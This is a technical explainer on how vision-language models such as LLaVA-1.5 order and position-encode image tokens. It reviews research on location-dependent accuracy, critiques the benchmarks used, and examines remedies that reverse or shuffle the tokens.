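# Renumbering and reordering image tokens so that vision-language models are equally accurate across the image

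## How an image becomes a numbered sequence of tokens

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. It can answer questions about a photograph, caption it, or give the coordinates of an object that the user describes. A vision encoder first turns the image into vectors called image tokens, which the language model then processes together with the text tokens. Most designs arrange the image tokens in one sequence, row by row from top to bottom and left to right within each row. This is usually called raster order.

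A photograph has no first or last corner, so arranging its tokens in a line is somewhat arbitrary and may reduce accuracy. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a model's accuracy depended on where in the picture they pasted an object, and they attributed this to the way the language model numbers its tokens. The location gap is the difference in accuracy when the same content sits in different parts of the image. One family of remedies tries to close this gap by changing the order of the image tokens, the numbers those tokens carry, or the rule about which tokens may attend to which, while leaving the image unchanged. Judging these remedies requires knowing how the default works, including its arithmetic.

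### From pixels to 576 tokens

Much of the work on this problem uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It takes a 336 by 336 pixel image. Its vision encoder, a version of CLIP, cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels wide. Since 336 / 14 = 24, this gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches.

The encoder is itself a transformer, with 24 layers. Every patch attends to every other patch, and the encoder has its own position embeddings. So the vector it outputs for each patch already contains some information about the patch's surroundings and position before the language model assigns its own position numbers. Scrambling or removing those numbers therefore does not erase all spatial information.

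*X-LLaVA* (2024) describes the encoder output in LLaVA-1.5 as a table of 576 vectors with 1,024 entries each. A projector then expands each vector to the width of the language model's word vectors, which *X-LLaVA* lists as 5,120 entries. The projector was a single matrix in the original LLaVA, according to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and is a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. Both versions process each token separately and keep the tokens in the same order. The 576 projected vectors go before the question's text tokens, and the language model, Vicuna, writes its answer one token at a time. The smaller version of Vicuna has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and image tokens pass through all of them, as text tokens do.

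In each of those layers, every token produces a query, a key and a value vector. The layer takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divides it by the square root of their dimension d, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. The token's new content is the weighted sum of the values. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask comes from language modelling, where a model that predicts the next word must not have access to that word. The same mask applies to image tokens, although the parts of a photograph have no inherent order.

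### Rotary position embedding

A plain dot product contains no information about how far apart two tokens are. Most current language models add this information with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, introduced in *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021). Each token gets a position index, a whole number that marks its place, and RoPE rotates the token's query and key by an angle proportional to that index.

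With vectors of only two entries, a token at index m has its query (x, y) turned by the angle mθ, where θ is a fixed constant:

(x, y) → (x cos mθ − y sin mθ, x sin mθ + y cos mθ)

Write Rₘ for this rotation. The score between a query q at index m and a key k at index n is then

(Rₘq)ᵀ(Rₙk) = qᵀRₙ₋ₘk

Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the product rotates the key forward by nθ and back by mθ. The net rotation depends only on the difference n − m.

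For example, suppose θ is 30 degrees and the query and key are both (1, 0). With the query at index 5 and the key at index 3, the query turns by 150 degrees to (−0.87, 0.5), the key turns by 90 degrees to (0, 1), and their dot product is 0.5. If both tokens move seven places along, to 12 and 10, the query turns by 360 degrees, back to (1, 0), the key turns by 300 degrees to (0.5, −0.87), and the dot product is again 0.5. For this pair of vectors, the dot product is always 0.5 at two steps apart, 0.87 at one step, 0 at three and −1 at six. At twelve steps it is 1 again, the same as if the tokens shared an index.

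Real queries and keys are longer, so RoPE splits a vector of d entries into d/2 pairs and rotates the i-th pair by θᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d) radians per step. The first pair turns by one radian per step, or almost 92 full turns over 576 steps. The last pair turns by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian per step, or about four degrees over 576 steps. The full score is the sum over all pairs.

That sum is the origin of the idea behind most of the remedies. Su and colleagues state that under RoPE the score decays as the distance between two tokens grows, and they call this long-term decay. Their argument runs as follows. Let hᵢ be what pair i would contribute from content alone (a complex number), and let Sⱼ be the sum of the first j rotations at a given distance. A rearrangement of the sum then gives

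|score| ≤ max|hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ| × Σ|Sᵢ₊₁|

The first factor depends on the content of the tokens, and the second depends only on the distance between them. At distance zero, all the rotations point the same way and add up. At larger distances, they point in different directions and partly cancel. A plot by Su and colleagues shows the average size of the sums falling over distances up to about 250.

This means that the upper limit on the score falls with distance, but the score itself need not. Within that limit, a trained model can have queries and keys that favour a distant token, and in the example above a single pair returned to full strength after twelve steps. The plot also stops at less than half the length of a LLaVA-1.5 image. Papers on images tend to make a stronger claim. Xing and colleagues define long-term decay as a decrease in attention itself with distance. Chen, Li and colleagues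 (2025), in *Advancing General Multimodal Capability of Vision-language Models with Pyramid-descent Visual Position Encoding*, state that the score decreases as distance grows, and *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) still lists the decay as a property that follows from the choice of rotation speeds. Other papers disagree, including *HoPE* (2024), which reports that trained models show decay only locally and a U-shaped pattern overall. Long-term decay is therefore best treated as a claim that RoPE tends to weaken attention between tokens whose indices are far apart.

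### Raster order on the grid

If the rows and columns of the grid are numbered from 1 to 24, the token in row r and column c has index 24(r − 1) + c in raster order. The indices of horizontal neighbours differ by 1 and those of vertical neighbours by 24, although the patches touch in both cases. The last token of one row and the first of the next also have indices that differ by 1, but their patches lie on opposite sides of the image.

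The first text token has index 577, so it is 1 step from the bottom-right image token, 24 from the bottom-left, 553 from the top-right and 576 from the top-left. Distance to the question therefore depends almost entirely on vertical position. Moving an object from the top edge to the bottom brings it 552 steps closer, while moving it from the left edge to the right brings it only 23 steps closer. If distance causes the location gap, the gap should be mainly between the top and bottom of the image.

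LLaVA-style models usually also have a fixed instruction before the image. It raises every later index by the same amount, and because RoPE depends only on differences between indices, the distances between image and question don't change. The answer's fiftieth token is 49 steps further from every image token than its first, so the top-left corner is still 575 steps further away than the bottom-right.

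### Order, index and mask

Three settings determine how the language model handles this sequence of tokens, and the remedies often change more than one at once. The order is the sequence in which the tokens enter the model. The position indices are the numbers RoPE uses for its rotations. The mask specifies which tokens each token may attend to. By default, the order determines the other two, since a token's index is its place in the sequence and the mask lets each token attend to those before it.

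The order of the tokens affects the language model only through their indices and the attention mask. If a programmer shuffled the tokens in memory but kept each token's index and the list of tokens it can attend to, the model would give the same answer.

Changing only the indices is different from reordering the tokens, as two ways of reversing an image show. The first assigns the indices backwards, from 576 for the top-left token to 1 for the bottom-right, and leaves the token order and the mask unchanged. The second feeds in the tokens from the bottom-right corner to the top-left, and the indices and mask follow the new order.

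| | Top-left token: steps to the text | Top-left token: image tokens it may attend to | Bottom-right token: steps to the text | Bottom-right token: image tokens it may attend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 576 | 1 | 1 | 576 |
| Indices reversed, order and mask kept | 1 | 1 | 576 | 576 |
| Order reversed, indices and mask follow | 1 | 576 | 576 | 1 |

(The counts include the token itself.) In raster order, the tokens closest to the question can also gather information from most of the image. Reversing the token order moves both advantages to the top-left corner, so comparing the first and third rows of the table cannot separate the effect of distance from that of masking. Reversing only the indices separates the two effects, but image tokens then attend to tokens with higher indices than their own, which produces rotations in a direction that did not occur in the language model's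 training on text.

Two tokens may also share an index. RoPE then applies no net rotation between them, and any later token is equally far from both, so the attention score can distinguish them only by content. As an extreme case, Chen and colleagues include a control condition that puts every image token 1 step from the text. Among tokens with the same index, "earlier" has no obvious meaning, so it is unclear how the mask should treat them. Chen and colleagues rebuild the mask from the indices in their own method, and Xing and colleagues also pair their new indices with a new mask. Any gain from such a method could therefore come from the indices, the mask or both, and crediting the indices requires a further experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. Some models, such as the Qwen models that use M-RoPE, replace the single index with separate indices for time, height and width.

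### The usual benchmarks

Most papers in this area support their claims with four kinds of test, none of which anyone designed to measure a location gap.

POPE tests for object hallucination, stating that an object is in the image when it is not. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) took 500 photographs from the MSCOCO collection and asked six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half the objects asked about are present. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks them at random, the popular version uses the most frequent objects in the collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. The yes-or-no format makes the test fairly robust to wording. The answers also seem to reflect how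 a model would describe an image unprompted, since none of the 1,303 objects whose presence InstructBLIP denied appeared in its captions. But a model that answers yes to every question still gets 66.7 on the main score, F1. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters already scores 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the random, popular and adversarial versions. Li and colleagues also deliberately left out errors about the number, attributes and positions of objects.

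CHAIR measures hallucination in free-form captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) defines one version as the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and another as the share of captions that contain at least one such object. Lower is better for both. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, matched through a list of synonyms, and it doesn't penalize omissions, so a model that writes short captions can score well. The score also depends on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the captions got longer and the share of hallucinated objects rose from 10.5 to 18.8 percent. A drop in CHAIR therefore means little unless caption length stays about the same.

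*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark with 14 subtasks, again with yes-or-no questions. Each image comes with two questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, for a maximum of 200. Papers on hallucination often report only existence, count, position and colour, a subset that *Generate, but Verify* (2025) calls MME-Hall. Each of these four subtasks has just 30 images and 60 questions, so a single changed answer can move a score by 5 points (1.7 for the question and 3.3 for the image). Many of the differences that papers report on these subtasks amount to a handful of answers. The position subtask tests whether a model knows where an object is. Its name can mislead, because a model could do well on it overall while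 failing more often in one corner of the image than in another.

Referring-expression tests measure grounding, the linking of words to the right region of the image. The model gets a phrase and returns a box, which counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds 0.5. *Phrase Decoupling Cross-Modal Hierarchical Matching and Progressive Position Correction for Visual Grounding* (2024) uses this standard rule. All boxes above the threshold count equally, so a method that only sharpens boxes may show no gain. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) describes the three datasets that supply the phrases. People wrote the RefCOCO phrases in a two-player game with no limits on wording, and "giraffe on left" is typical. RefCOCO+ bans location words, and RefCOCOg has longer phrases, averaging 8.4 words against 3.6 in RefCOCO. About half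 the objects are people. LLaVA-1.5's training data includes RefCOCO data, so its score partly reflects practice on the same kind of phrase.

Each headline score is an average over objects in all parts of the image. If half the questions concern the upper half of the image and half the lower, a model that is right 90 percent of the time in the upper half and 80 percent in the lower scores 85, the same as a model that is right 85 percent of the time everywhere. A remedy could therefore raise the POPE score while widening the accuracy gap between locations.

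## How accuracy varies with an object's location

Measuring a location gap requires purpose-made images that show the same content in several places, with everything else unchanged. Several groups built such images in 2025 and 2026. Nearly every model they tested was more accurate in some places than in others, but the less accurate places differ by model and task.

### The same picture in nine cells

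In *From Bias to Balance*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 captioned pictures at random from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web. They placed each picture in a 3 by 3 grid with eight others from LAION, once in each of the nine cells, which gave 90,000 composites. For each composite, the model received the caption and had to answer yes or no to whether any of the sub-images matched it. The first version of the paper appeared in September 2025, and a February 2026 revision covers a partly different set of models.

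The table shows the percentage accuracy of unmodified models in each cell. Zhu and colleagues number the cells from 0 to 8, presumably in reading order, and the table is arranged that way. The figures for LLaVA-NeXT (here with a Llama 3 language model) and Gemma 3 come from the first version.

| Model | Top row (left, centre, right) | Middle row | Bottom row | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68.9, 77.6, 70.9 | 58.5, 69.8, 62.5 | 55.2, 63.9, 57.2 | 48.80 |
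| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 75.7, 77.8, 71.7 | 71.0, 65.9, 68.4 | 65.9, 72.4, 68.8 | 14.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.8, 83.1, 78.1 | 85.1, 84.4, 79.0 | 84.4, 82.9, 77.6 | 7.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.9, 80.0, 81.7 | 83.8, 81.7, 83.6 | 84.2, 82.6, 83.1 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.3, 81.8, 82.6 | 82.4, 81.5, 81.7 | 82.5, 81.9, 81.0 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.3, 70.6, 71.6 | 69.9, 70.4, 70.8 | 68.6, 68.4, 70.4 | 0.95 |

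The variance is the average squared distance of the nine accuracies from their mean, so its square root shows roughly how far a typical cell lies from the model's average. For LLaVA-v1.6, the variance is 14.93, which puts a typical cell almost 4 points from the average. The revision also reports variances of 5.98 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.82 for InternVL3-8B, or distances of about 2.4 and 1.7 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the distance is 1.2 points. Even with 10,000 questions per cell, chance alone could produce a variance of up to about 0.15 at 82 percent accuracy, so much of the 0.25 variance for Qwen2.5-VL-32B may be noise.

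The two versions calculate the variance differently. The first divides the sum of squares by n − 1, which is 8 here, and the revision divides it by n, which is 9. The variance therefore fell from 16.79 to 14.93 for LLaVA-v1.6 and from 1.74 to 1.54 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although their accuracies did not change. Comparing a baseline from the first version with a remedy from the revision would make the variance look 11 percent lower even if the remedy had no effect. The table divides by 9 throughout.

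In both LLaVA models, accuracy under raster order is highest in the top row, but it should rise from the top row to the bottom if distance to the question caused these differences. LLaVA-NeXT averages 72.5 percent in the top row and 58.7 percent in the bottom row. It can split a large image into several pieces, so its token distances aren't exactly those of LLaVA-1.5, but a 14-point drop is hard to reconcile with long-term decay, which predicts a rise. In Gemma 3, the three rows are within about a point of one another, while the left column averages 84.4 percent and the right column 78.2 percent, although the right is slightly closer to the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the only model whose accuracy clearly differs in the direction that decay predicts, and the difference is 2 points.

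Zhu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL at several resolutions. Higher resolution means more image tokens and therefore longer distances, but the pattern stayed much the same, and the bias in cells far from the text was stronger at low resolution. They conclude that long-term decay does not explain the unevenness.

### Every correct answer is yes

The probe has a serious weakness because every composite contains the matching picture. The right answer to all 90,000 questions is therefore yes, and "accuracy" only measures how often the model answers yes. A program that always printed "yes" would score 100 percent in every cell, with zero variance.

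A milder bias towards yes also distorts the results. Suppose a model answers yes whenever its evidence for a match exceeds some threshold, and the evidence tends to be weaker in one corner. With a strict threshold, it might answer yes to 80 percent of the questions in its best cell and 60 percent in its worst. If the evidence follows a bell curve, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises these figures to about 97 and 90 percent. The average rises and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 7, although the model distinguishes matches from non-matches no better than before. This is a reason to be cautious about shared position indices, which lift some models above 90 percent on this probe.

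The same problem affects comparisons between models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B averages 70.1 percent, far below the 7-billion-parameter version's 82.5 percent. The larger model may be worse at finding the picture, or it may require a closer match before answering yes, and the probe cannot distinguish between these explanations. Captions from the web often describe their images loosely, so a model that required a close match would reject many of them.

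Negative questions would help by showing how often a model wrongly says yes. The simplest kind would pair each composite with a caption that fits none of its nine pictures. A remedy that raised correct and false yes answers together would then gain little. But with no matching picture there is no target location, so these questions would give only one false-yes rate for the whole grid. Measuring a rate for each cell would require near misses. For a caption about a brown dog on a sofa, the near miss could be a picture of a brown dog on a bed, moved through all nine cells. If a model accepted both the match and the near miss more often in the top row, it would have a lower threshold for saying yes there, but not necessarily better perception.

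### Edges against the centre

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models with questions that cannot be answered "yes". The model had to name a single object, which was one of eight animals or two vehicles, or say which of eight directions an arrow pointed in. The researchers varied the position, background and size of the object or arrow, with sizes ranging from half the width of the image down to a twentieth. For seven models, they compared accuracy in the middle of the image with accuracy in the surrounding area.

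All seven models scored higher in the surrounding area than in the middle on both tasks. With arrows, the middle and surrounding scores were 15.3 and 18.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5, 39.4 and 44.1 for Qwen2-VL, 21.6 and 30.3 for InternVL, and 27.2 and 35.9 for Llama 3.2 11B. The gap averages 5 points across the seven. Fan and colleagues found this surprising because earlier theory about vision networks suggests that they perceive the centre best.

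The object results add little evidence of an edge advantage. Four of the seven gaps are below 0.1 points, and LLaVA-1.6 scored 1.94 percent in the middle and 1.95 percent around it. When a model names only 2 percent of objects correctly, it is failing everywhere, and we can't tell from its score where it sees well. Low accuracy also limits the arrow results for LLaVA-1.5, which scored little better than the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing. The evidence comes mainly from the arrow results of four models (Qwen2-VL, Ovis, InternVL and Llama 3.2), whose gaps range from 4.7 to 8.7 points.

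Comparing the middle of the image with everything around it also groups the top with the bottom and the left with the right. In the 3 by 3 probe, the same comparison gives opposite results for two models. LLaVA-v1.6 is more accurate away from the center, scoring 65.9 percent in the central cell and averaging 71.4 percent in the other eight. LLaVA-NeXT scores 69.8 percent in the central cell and 64.3 percent elsewhere. Even LLaVA-style models, then, are not all more accurate at the edges. These two use different language models, Mistral and Llama 3.

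The vision encoder may favour yet another part of the image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports a centre bias in CLIP and related encoders. The task is to identify what an image shows when a small picture of an object is placed in either the central cell or an outer cell of an otherwise uniform canvas. However, Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on an encoder's output and saw position patterns similar to those of complete vision-language models.

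*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) maps accuracy in finer detail. It uses 72 simple objects, which combine four shapes, six colours and three kinds of surface, and places each one alone in every cell of a 9 by 9 grid, for 5,832 images. The models chose from a list of possible answers. Recognition varied considerably by cell, even though all four vision-language models averaged at least 97 percent on shape. When asked where the object was, the models did best if it was in a corner or the centre, which fits neither a simple edge advantage nor a simple centre advantage.

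### Left before right

Location can also affect the order in which a model describes things. In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) joined 50 pairs of pictures side by side. They also made a version of each pair with the sides swapped, so that the pictures' content could not favour one side. Given the prompt "Describe the image", Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first in 97 percent of cases. AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, which is read from right to left, did the same.

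The abstract presents the 97 percent as a result across architectures, but Chaudhary and colleagues ran the neutral test on only these two models. They ran a different test on seven models, asking each to describe the image from left to right and then from right to left, and subtracting the length of the second description from that of the first. The average difference was 473 characters for InternVL2-8B, 394 for InternVL3-8B, 81 for Qwen2-VL-7B, 54 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 3 for GPT-5 Nano.

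Their interpretation of a positive difference as extra attention to the left side doesn't follow, because the extra words in a longer answer to the left-to-right prompt could be about either picture. The measure is also unstable. When the prompt asked for a structured answer with one field per picture, the difference for InternVL2-8B fell from 473 characters to 34. When pairs of desktop screenshots replaced the photographs, the difference for GPT-5 Nano went from 3 to −180.

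The 97 percent figure is more reliable, but it measures the order in which a model describes the pictures, not its accuracy. A model can describe the left picture first and still get both right. The Arabic result does not rule out that models learn this order from text. AIN started from an existing model, and Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this model's earlier training may have set the order.

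### Pointing and clicking

Few researchers have measured how grounding accuracy varies across the image. The main results from 2025 and 2026 are for predicting points rather than bounding boxes in synthetic images and screenshots. Researchers could easily use existing predictions to break down RefCOCO scores by region, and the results would be more relevant to the remedies, most of which target photographs.

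Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, fine-tuned four models to give the coordinates of every target object in an image before counting them. The images again used a 9 by 9 grid, with one to nine objects in training and 10 to 18 in testing. Overall F1, which penalizes both missed objects and false points, ranged from 94.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 99.9 percent for InternVL3.5-8B. Both Qwen2.5-VL models and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 did better on the left side of the image, while InternVL3.5 scored almost the same across the image. Alghisi and colleagues suspect a bias in the Qwen family, since LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 also has a Qwen language model. The task may also contribute. If a model lists its points from left to right and stops too early, as it might with more objects than its training images had, the missing points will be on the right even if it detects objects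 equally well on both sides.

The most detailed measurements are for screenshots. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserted small icons into ten screenshots and asked models to click on them. It tested three kinds of icon at each position in a 40 by 40 grid, for 48,000 trials per model. The paper uses the term "blind zones" for places where a model often missed. To describe how large these zones are, it counts all cells with accuracy below 80 percent. To compare models, it uses the worst fifth of each model's cells, so that every model's zone is the same size. It then compared targets inside and outside each model's worst fifth on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of real targets in professional software.

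| Model | Cells below 80% | Where the weak cells lie | Real targets outside the worst fifth | Real targets inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | scattered | 52.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | band near the middle | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 46% | towards the right | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 63% | towards the right | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22% | narrow vertical region | 50.7% | 41.9% |

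Each cell had only 30 trials, so some cells would fall below 80 percent by chance. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall accuracy works out to about 92 percent, so chance would put fewer than 1 in 100 of its cells below 80 percent, but 8 percent of them were. Larger models are not necessarily more consistent across the image. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 19 percent accuracy in its weak cells, compared with 71 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B in its own, even though the smaller model had smaller icons to find.

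The gap on real targets averages 11.3 points, but it overstates the effect of location, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B. Li and colleagues report that this model's gap is 16.1 points overall, but only 7.1 for text targets alone and 9.9 for icons alone. The overall gap can exceed both only because the blind zones contain a larger share of icons, which are much harder to hit anywhere on the screen. Location therefore accounts for perhaps 7 to 10 of the 16.1 points.

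Another experiment gives better evidence that location itself affects accuracy. Li and colleagues shifted whole screenshots, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge, which moves a target without changing what the image contains. Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that moved a target neither into nor out of a blind zone changed accuracy by less than a point on average, so the shifting itself did not cause the drop.

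Jahin and Parvez (2026) also found a difference between left and right in *GUI-Primitives*. They tested 19 models on instructions such as clicking the button to the left of another one, and every proprietary model did better on "left of" than on "right of". When a click landed on one of the two candidate elements, it was the correct one 97 percent of the time for "left of" and 72 percent for "right of". They attribute this to the layout of Western interfaces. However, a button to the left of its neighbour can be anywhere on the screen, so the result concerns the relation between two elements more than the region they occupy.

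### Which patterns carry over

The most common pattern is lower accuracy on the right side of the image, which distance under raster order cannot explain. It appears in Gemma 3 on the nine-cell probe, in three of the four models that learned to point, and in GTA1 and UI-TARS on screenshots. However, InternVL3.5 points almost equally well everywhere, and LLaVA-NeXT is least accurate in the left column of the probe.

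Results are less consistent for top versus bottom and for edge versus centre. The LLaVA models are more accurate at the top of the nine-cell grid, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is slightly more accurate at the bottom, and Gemma 3 shows almost no vertical difference. Seven models read arrows better away from the centre, while LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 are better at finding a matching picture in the central cell than in the other cells on average. Most of these comparisons differ in both task and model, so it is often unclear which reverses the pattern.

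Because models differ in where they are weak, a remedy that favours particular places can make accuracy more even in one model and less even in another. If bringing image tokens closer to the text strengthens their influence, reversing raster order would help a model that is weak at the top, but in LLaVA-NeXT it would add to the 14-point lead that the top row already has. Placing the centre closest to the text would help LLaVA-v1.6, whose central cell is tied for its worst, but widen the gap in LLaVA-NeXT, whose central cell is 5.5 points above the average of the rest. The pasted-object test motivated several of the remedies, but its results can justify a new order only for models that share the pattern it found.

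## Reversed, shuffled and centre-out token orders

Feeding in the same image tokens in a different order is the simplest way to change which part of an image is close to the question. Every token still gets its own index, so in any order the distances to the first text token range from 1 to 576 steps and average 288.5. If distance causes the location gap, reordering can move the gap to another part of the image but cannot remove it.

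### Two models, two orders

Xing and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA to test this. One received the image tokens in raster order and the other in reverse, from bottom-right to top-left. Both went through LLaVA's usual two training stages, except that the second stage ran for 20,000 steps with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

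The researchers then took 3,000 labelled objects from COCO photographs, cropped each to its bounding box and pasted it onto a plain grey image at 144 positions in a 12 by 12 grid. At each position, they asked both models whether the object was in the image. Each grid cell spans 2 by 2 patches, so moving an object down one row brings it 48 steps closer to the question in raster order and takes it 48 steps further away in reverse order.

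The raster model gave 1,013 correct answers out of 3,000 (34 percent) when the object was in the top-left cell. It did best in a cell in the tenth row, with 1,563 correct answers (52 percent). The reversed model did better in the upper part of the image, with up to 1,489 correct answers in the third row. It did worst in the bottom-right corner, with 1,091. The table shows the counts along the left and right edges of the grid.

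| Grid row | Raster, left edge | Raster, right edge | Reversed, left edge | Reversed, right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 1,013 | 1,153 | 1,226 | 1,283 |
| 2 | 1,202 | 1,226 | 1,363 | 1,331 |
| 3 | 1,360 | 1,354 | 1,425 | 1,355 |
| 4 | 1,357 | 1,447 | 1,345 | 1,399 |
| 5 | 1,485 | 1,366 | 1,426 | 1,315 |
| 6 | 1,425 | 1,321 | 1,379 | 1,283 |
| 7 | 1,336 | 1,270 | 1,342 | 1,272 |
| 8 | 1,312 | 1,351 | 1,224 | 1,223 |
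| 9 | 1,500 | 1,469 | 1,364 | 1,294 |
| 10 | 1,504 | 1,407 | 1,366 | 1,240 |
| 11 | 1,426 | 1,388 | 1,294 | 1,238 |
| 12 (bottom) | 1,196 | 1,154 | 1,135 | 1,091 |

Averaged over the two edges, reversal adds 172 correct answers in the top row and 133 in the second. It loses between 108 and 156 in each of rows 8 to 11, and changes rows 3 to 7 by 55 or fewer. The order therefore seems to change accuracy by up to 5 or 6 percentage points, although each order was trained only once, so some of that could be ordinary variation between runs. Reversal moves the accuracy gap but does not close it, since the best and worst cells are still about 13 points apart, compared with 18 in the raster model. The reversed model is also about a point less accurate along the edges overall.

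### What distance leaves unexplained

Xing and colleagues conclude that long-term decay causes the pattern. The comparison between the two models is consistent with this explanation, but the counts within each model fit it poorly.

In the raster model, accuracy doesn't rise steadily as cells get closer to the question. The bottom row is closest, but its cells have only about 1,150 to 1,330 correct answers each, while the row just above it averages 1,492. The bottom-right cell is the closest of all 144, and its 1,154 correct answers barely exceed the top row's average of 1,141. Along the left edge, the count falls from 1,485 in the fifth row to 1,312 in the eighth, then jumps to 1,500 in the ninth. The same is true of the reversed model, whose closest cell, at the top left, scores lower than nine of the other eleven cells on the left edge.

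Both models do worse in the top and bottom rows than in the rows next to them, so something other than token order lowers accuracy there. Objects pasted at the border may be partly cut off, but that should also lower accuracy at the left and right edges, and in the ninth row the raster model's edge cells (1,500 and 1,469) are close to the row's average of 1,499. The cause could also be the vision encoder, or the training data if few objects in its photographs touch the top or bottom of the frame.

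Reversing the tokens also reverses which image tokens can attend to which under the causal mask, so even the difference between the two models need not come from distance. It is hard to predict which region the mask helps more. In raster order, the tokens of an object near the bottom can attend to the tokens above them, but on this canvas those are all grey. The tokens of an object near the top have few earlier image tokens to attend to, but almost every later image token can attend to them and pass their content on.

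More direct evidence for decay comes from Xing and colleagues, who ran LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 POPE questions and averaged the attention from question tokens to each image token. With RoPE, attention weakened from the bottom right of the image towards the top left. They measured this in the language model's first layer, though, and later layers may distribute attention differently.

The object is also always present, so the counts show only how often a model answers yes. Even in its best cell, the raster model answered no for almost half the objects, perhaps because an isolated crop on grey looks unlike anything in its training data. Its bias toward the lower part of the image is the opposite of what the two LLaVA models showed in the nine-cell probe, but those use different language models and the task was different.

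### Shuffling the tokens

If a model relied heavily on token order, shuffling the tokens should greatly reduce its performance. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the image tokens of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 after the encoder and projector. They then passed the tokens to the unchanged language model, which had learned only from tokens in raster order.

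| Benchmark | Raster order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions about photographs) | 78.20 | 77.35 | −0.85 |
| POPE | 87.30 | 87.10 | −0.20 |
| GQA (objects, attributes and relations) | 61.36 | 58.62 | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting and relative position) | 56.59 | 56.26 | −0.33 |

On a 3,000-question version of POPE, a drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of six correct answers, which makes POPE a poor test of token order. A random shuffle gives every patch the same expected distance from the question, so on the decay account it should help objects at the top of the image and hurt those at the bottom, and these effects could cancel out in the overall score.

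Since shuffling the image tokens lowers the score by only 0.2 points, a better order alone seems unlikely to add the several points that some remedies report on POPE. However, shuffling tokens in a trained model shows only how much that model uses their order, and training with a new order might change what the model learns about images. Still, a gain of several points is a reason to check the baseline and the training recipe before crediting the order.

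Qi and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 with fewer image tokens, averaging the original 576 down to 256, 64, 16 and 1. The largest loss on GQA, CV-Bench 2D and POPE was 8.5 percent, even though a model with one image token has no token order. They acknowledge that the benchmarks may not test spatial detail.

For a harder test, they drew 500 images of coloured shapes and wrote 3,000 questions, such as whether the circle is below the square. With its image tokens unshuffled, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 71 to 80 percent of the questions about absolute position, but only 34 to 39 percent of those about relative position. Shuffling does reduce accuracy on this kind of test. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 conference version of *Beyond Semantics* for a sharp drop on a synthetic benchmark without semantic shortcuts.

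Other models can be more sensitive. *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) shuffled the height and width indices of both image and text tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Five of six scores fell by 0.2 to 10.6 points, and the sixth rose by 3.3.

### Why order matters so little

Qi and colleagues blame the length of the image vectors. Text vectors entering LLaVA's language model have lengths of roughly 0.3 to 1, while image vectors range from about 10 to 1,000, and they argue that the long image vectors drown out the positional signal. Shrinking the image vectors to match the text and retraining raised accuracy on the coloured shapes from 56.6 to 59.3 percent and on CV-Bench 2D from 56.6 to 59.9, with no change on POPE. The gains suggest that vector length matters, but the proposed mechanism is doubtful because Vicuna rescales each vector before computing its query and key, so the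 length of an image vector does not directly enter the attention score.

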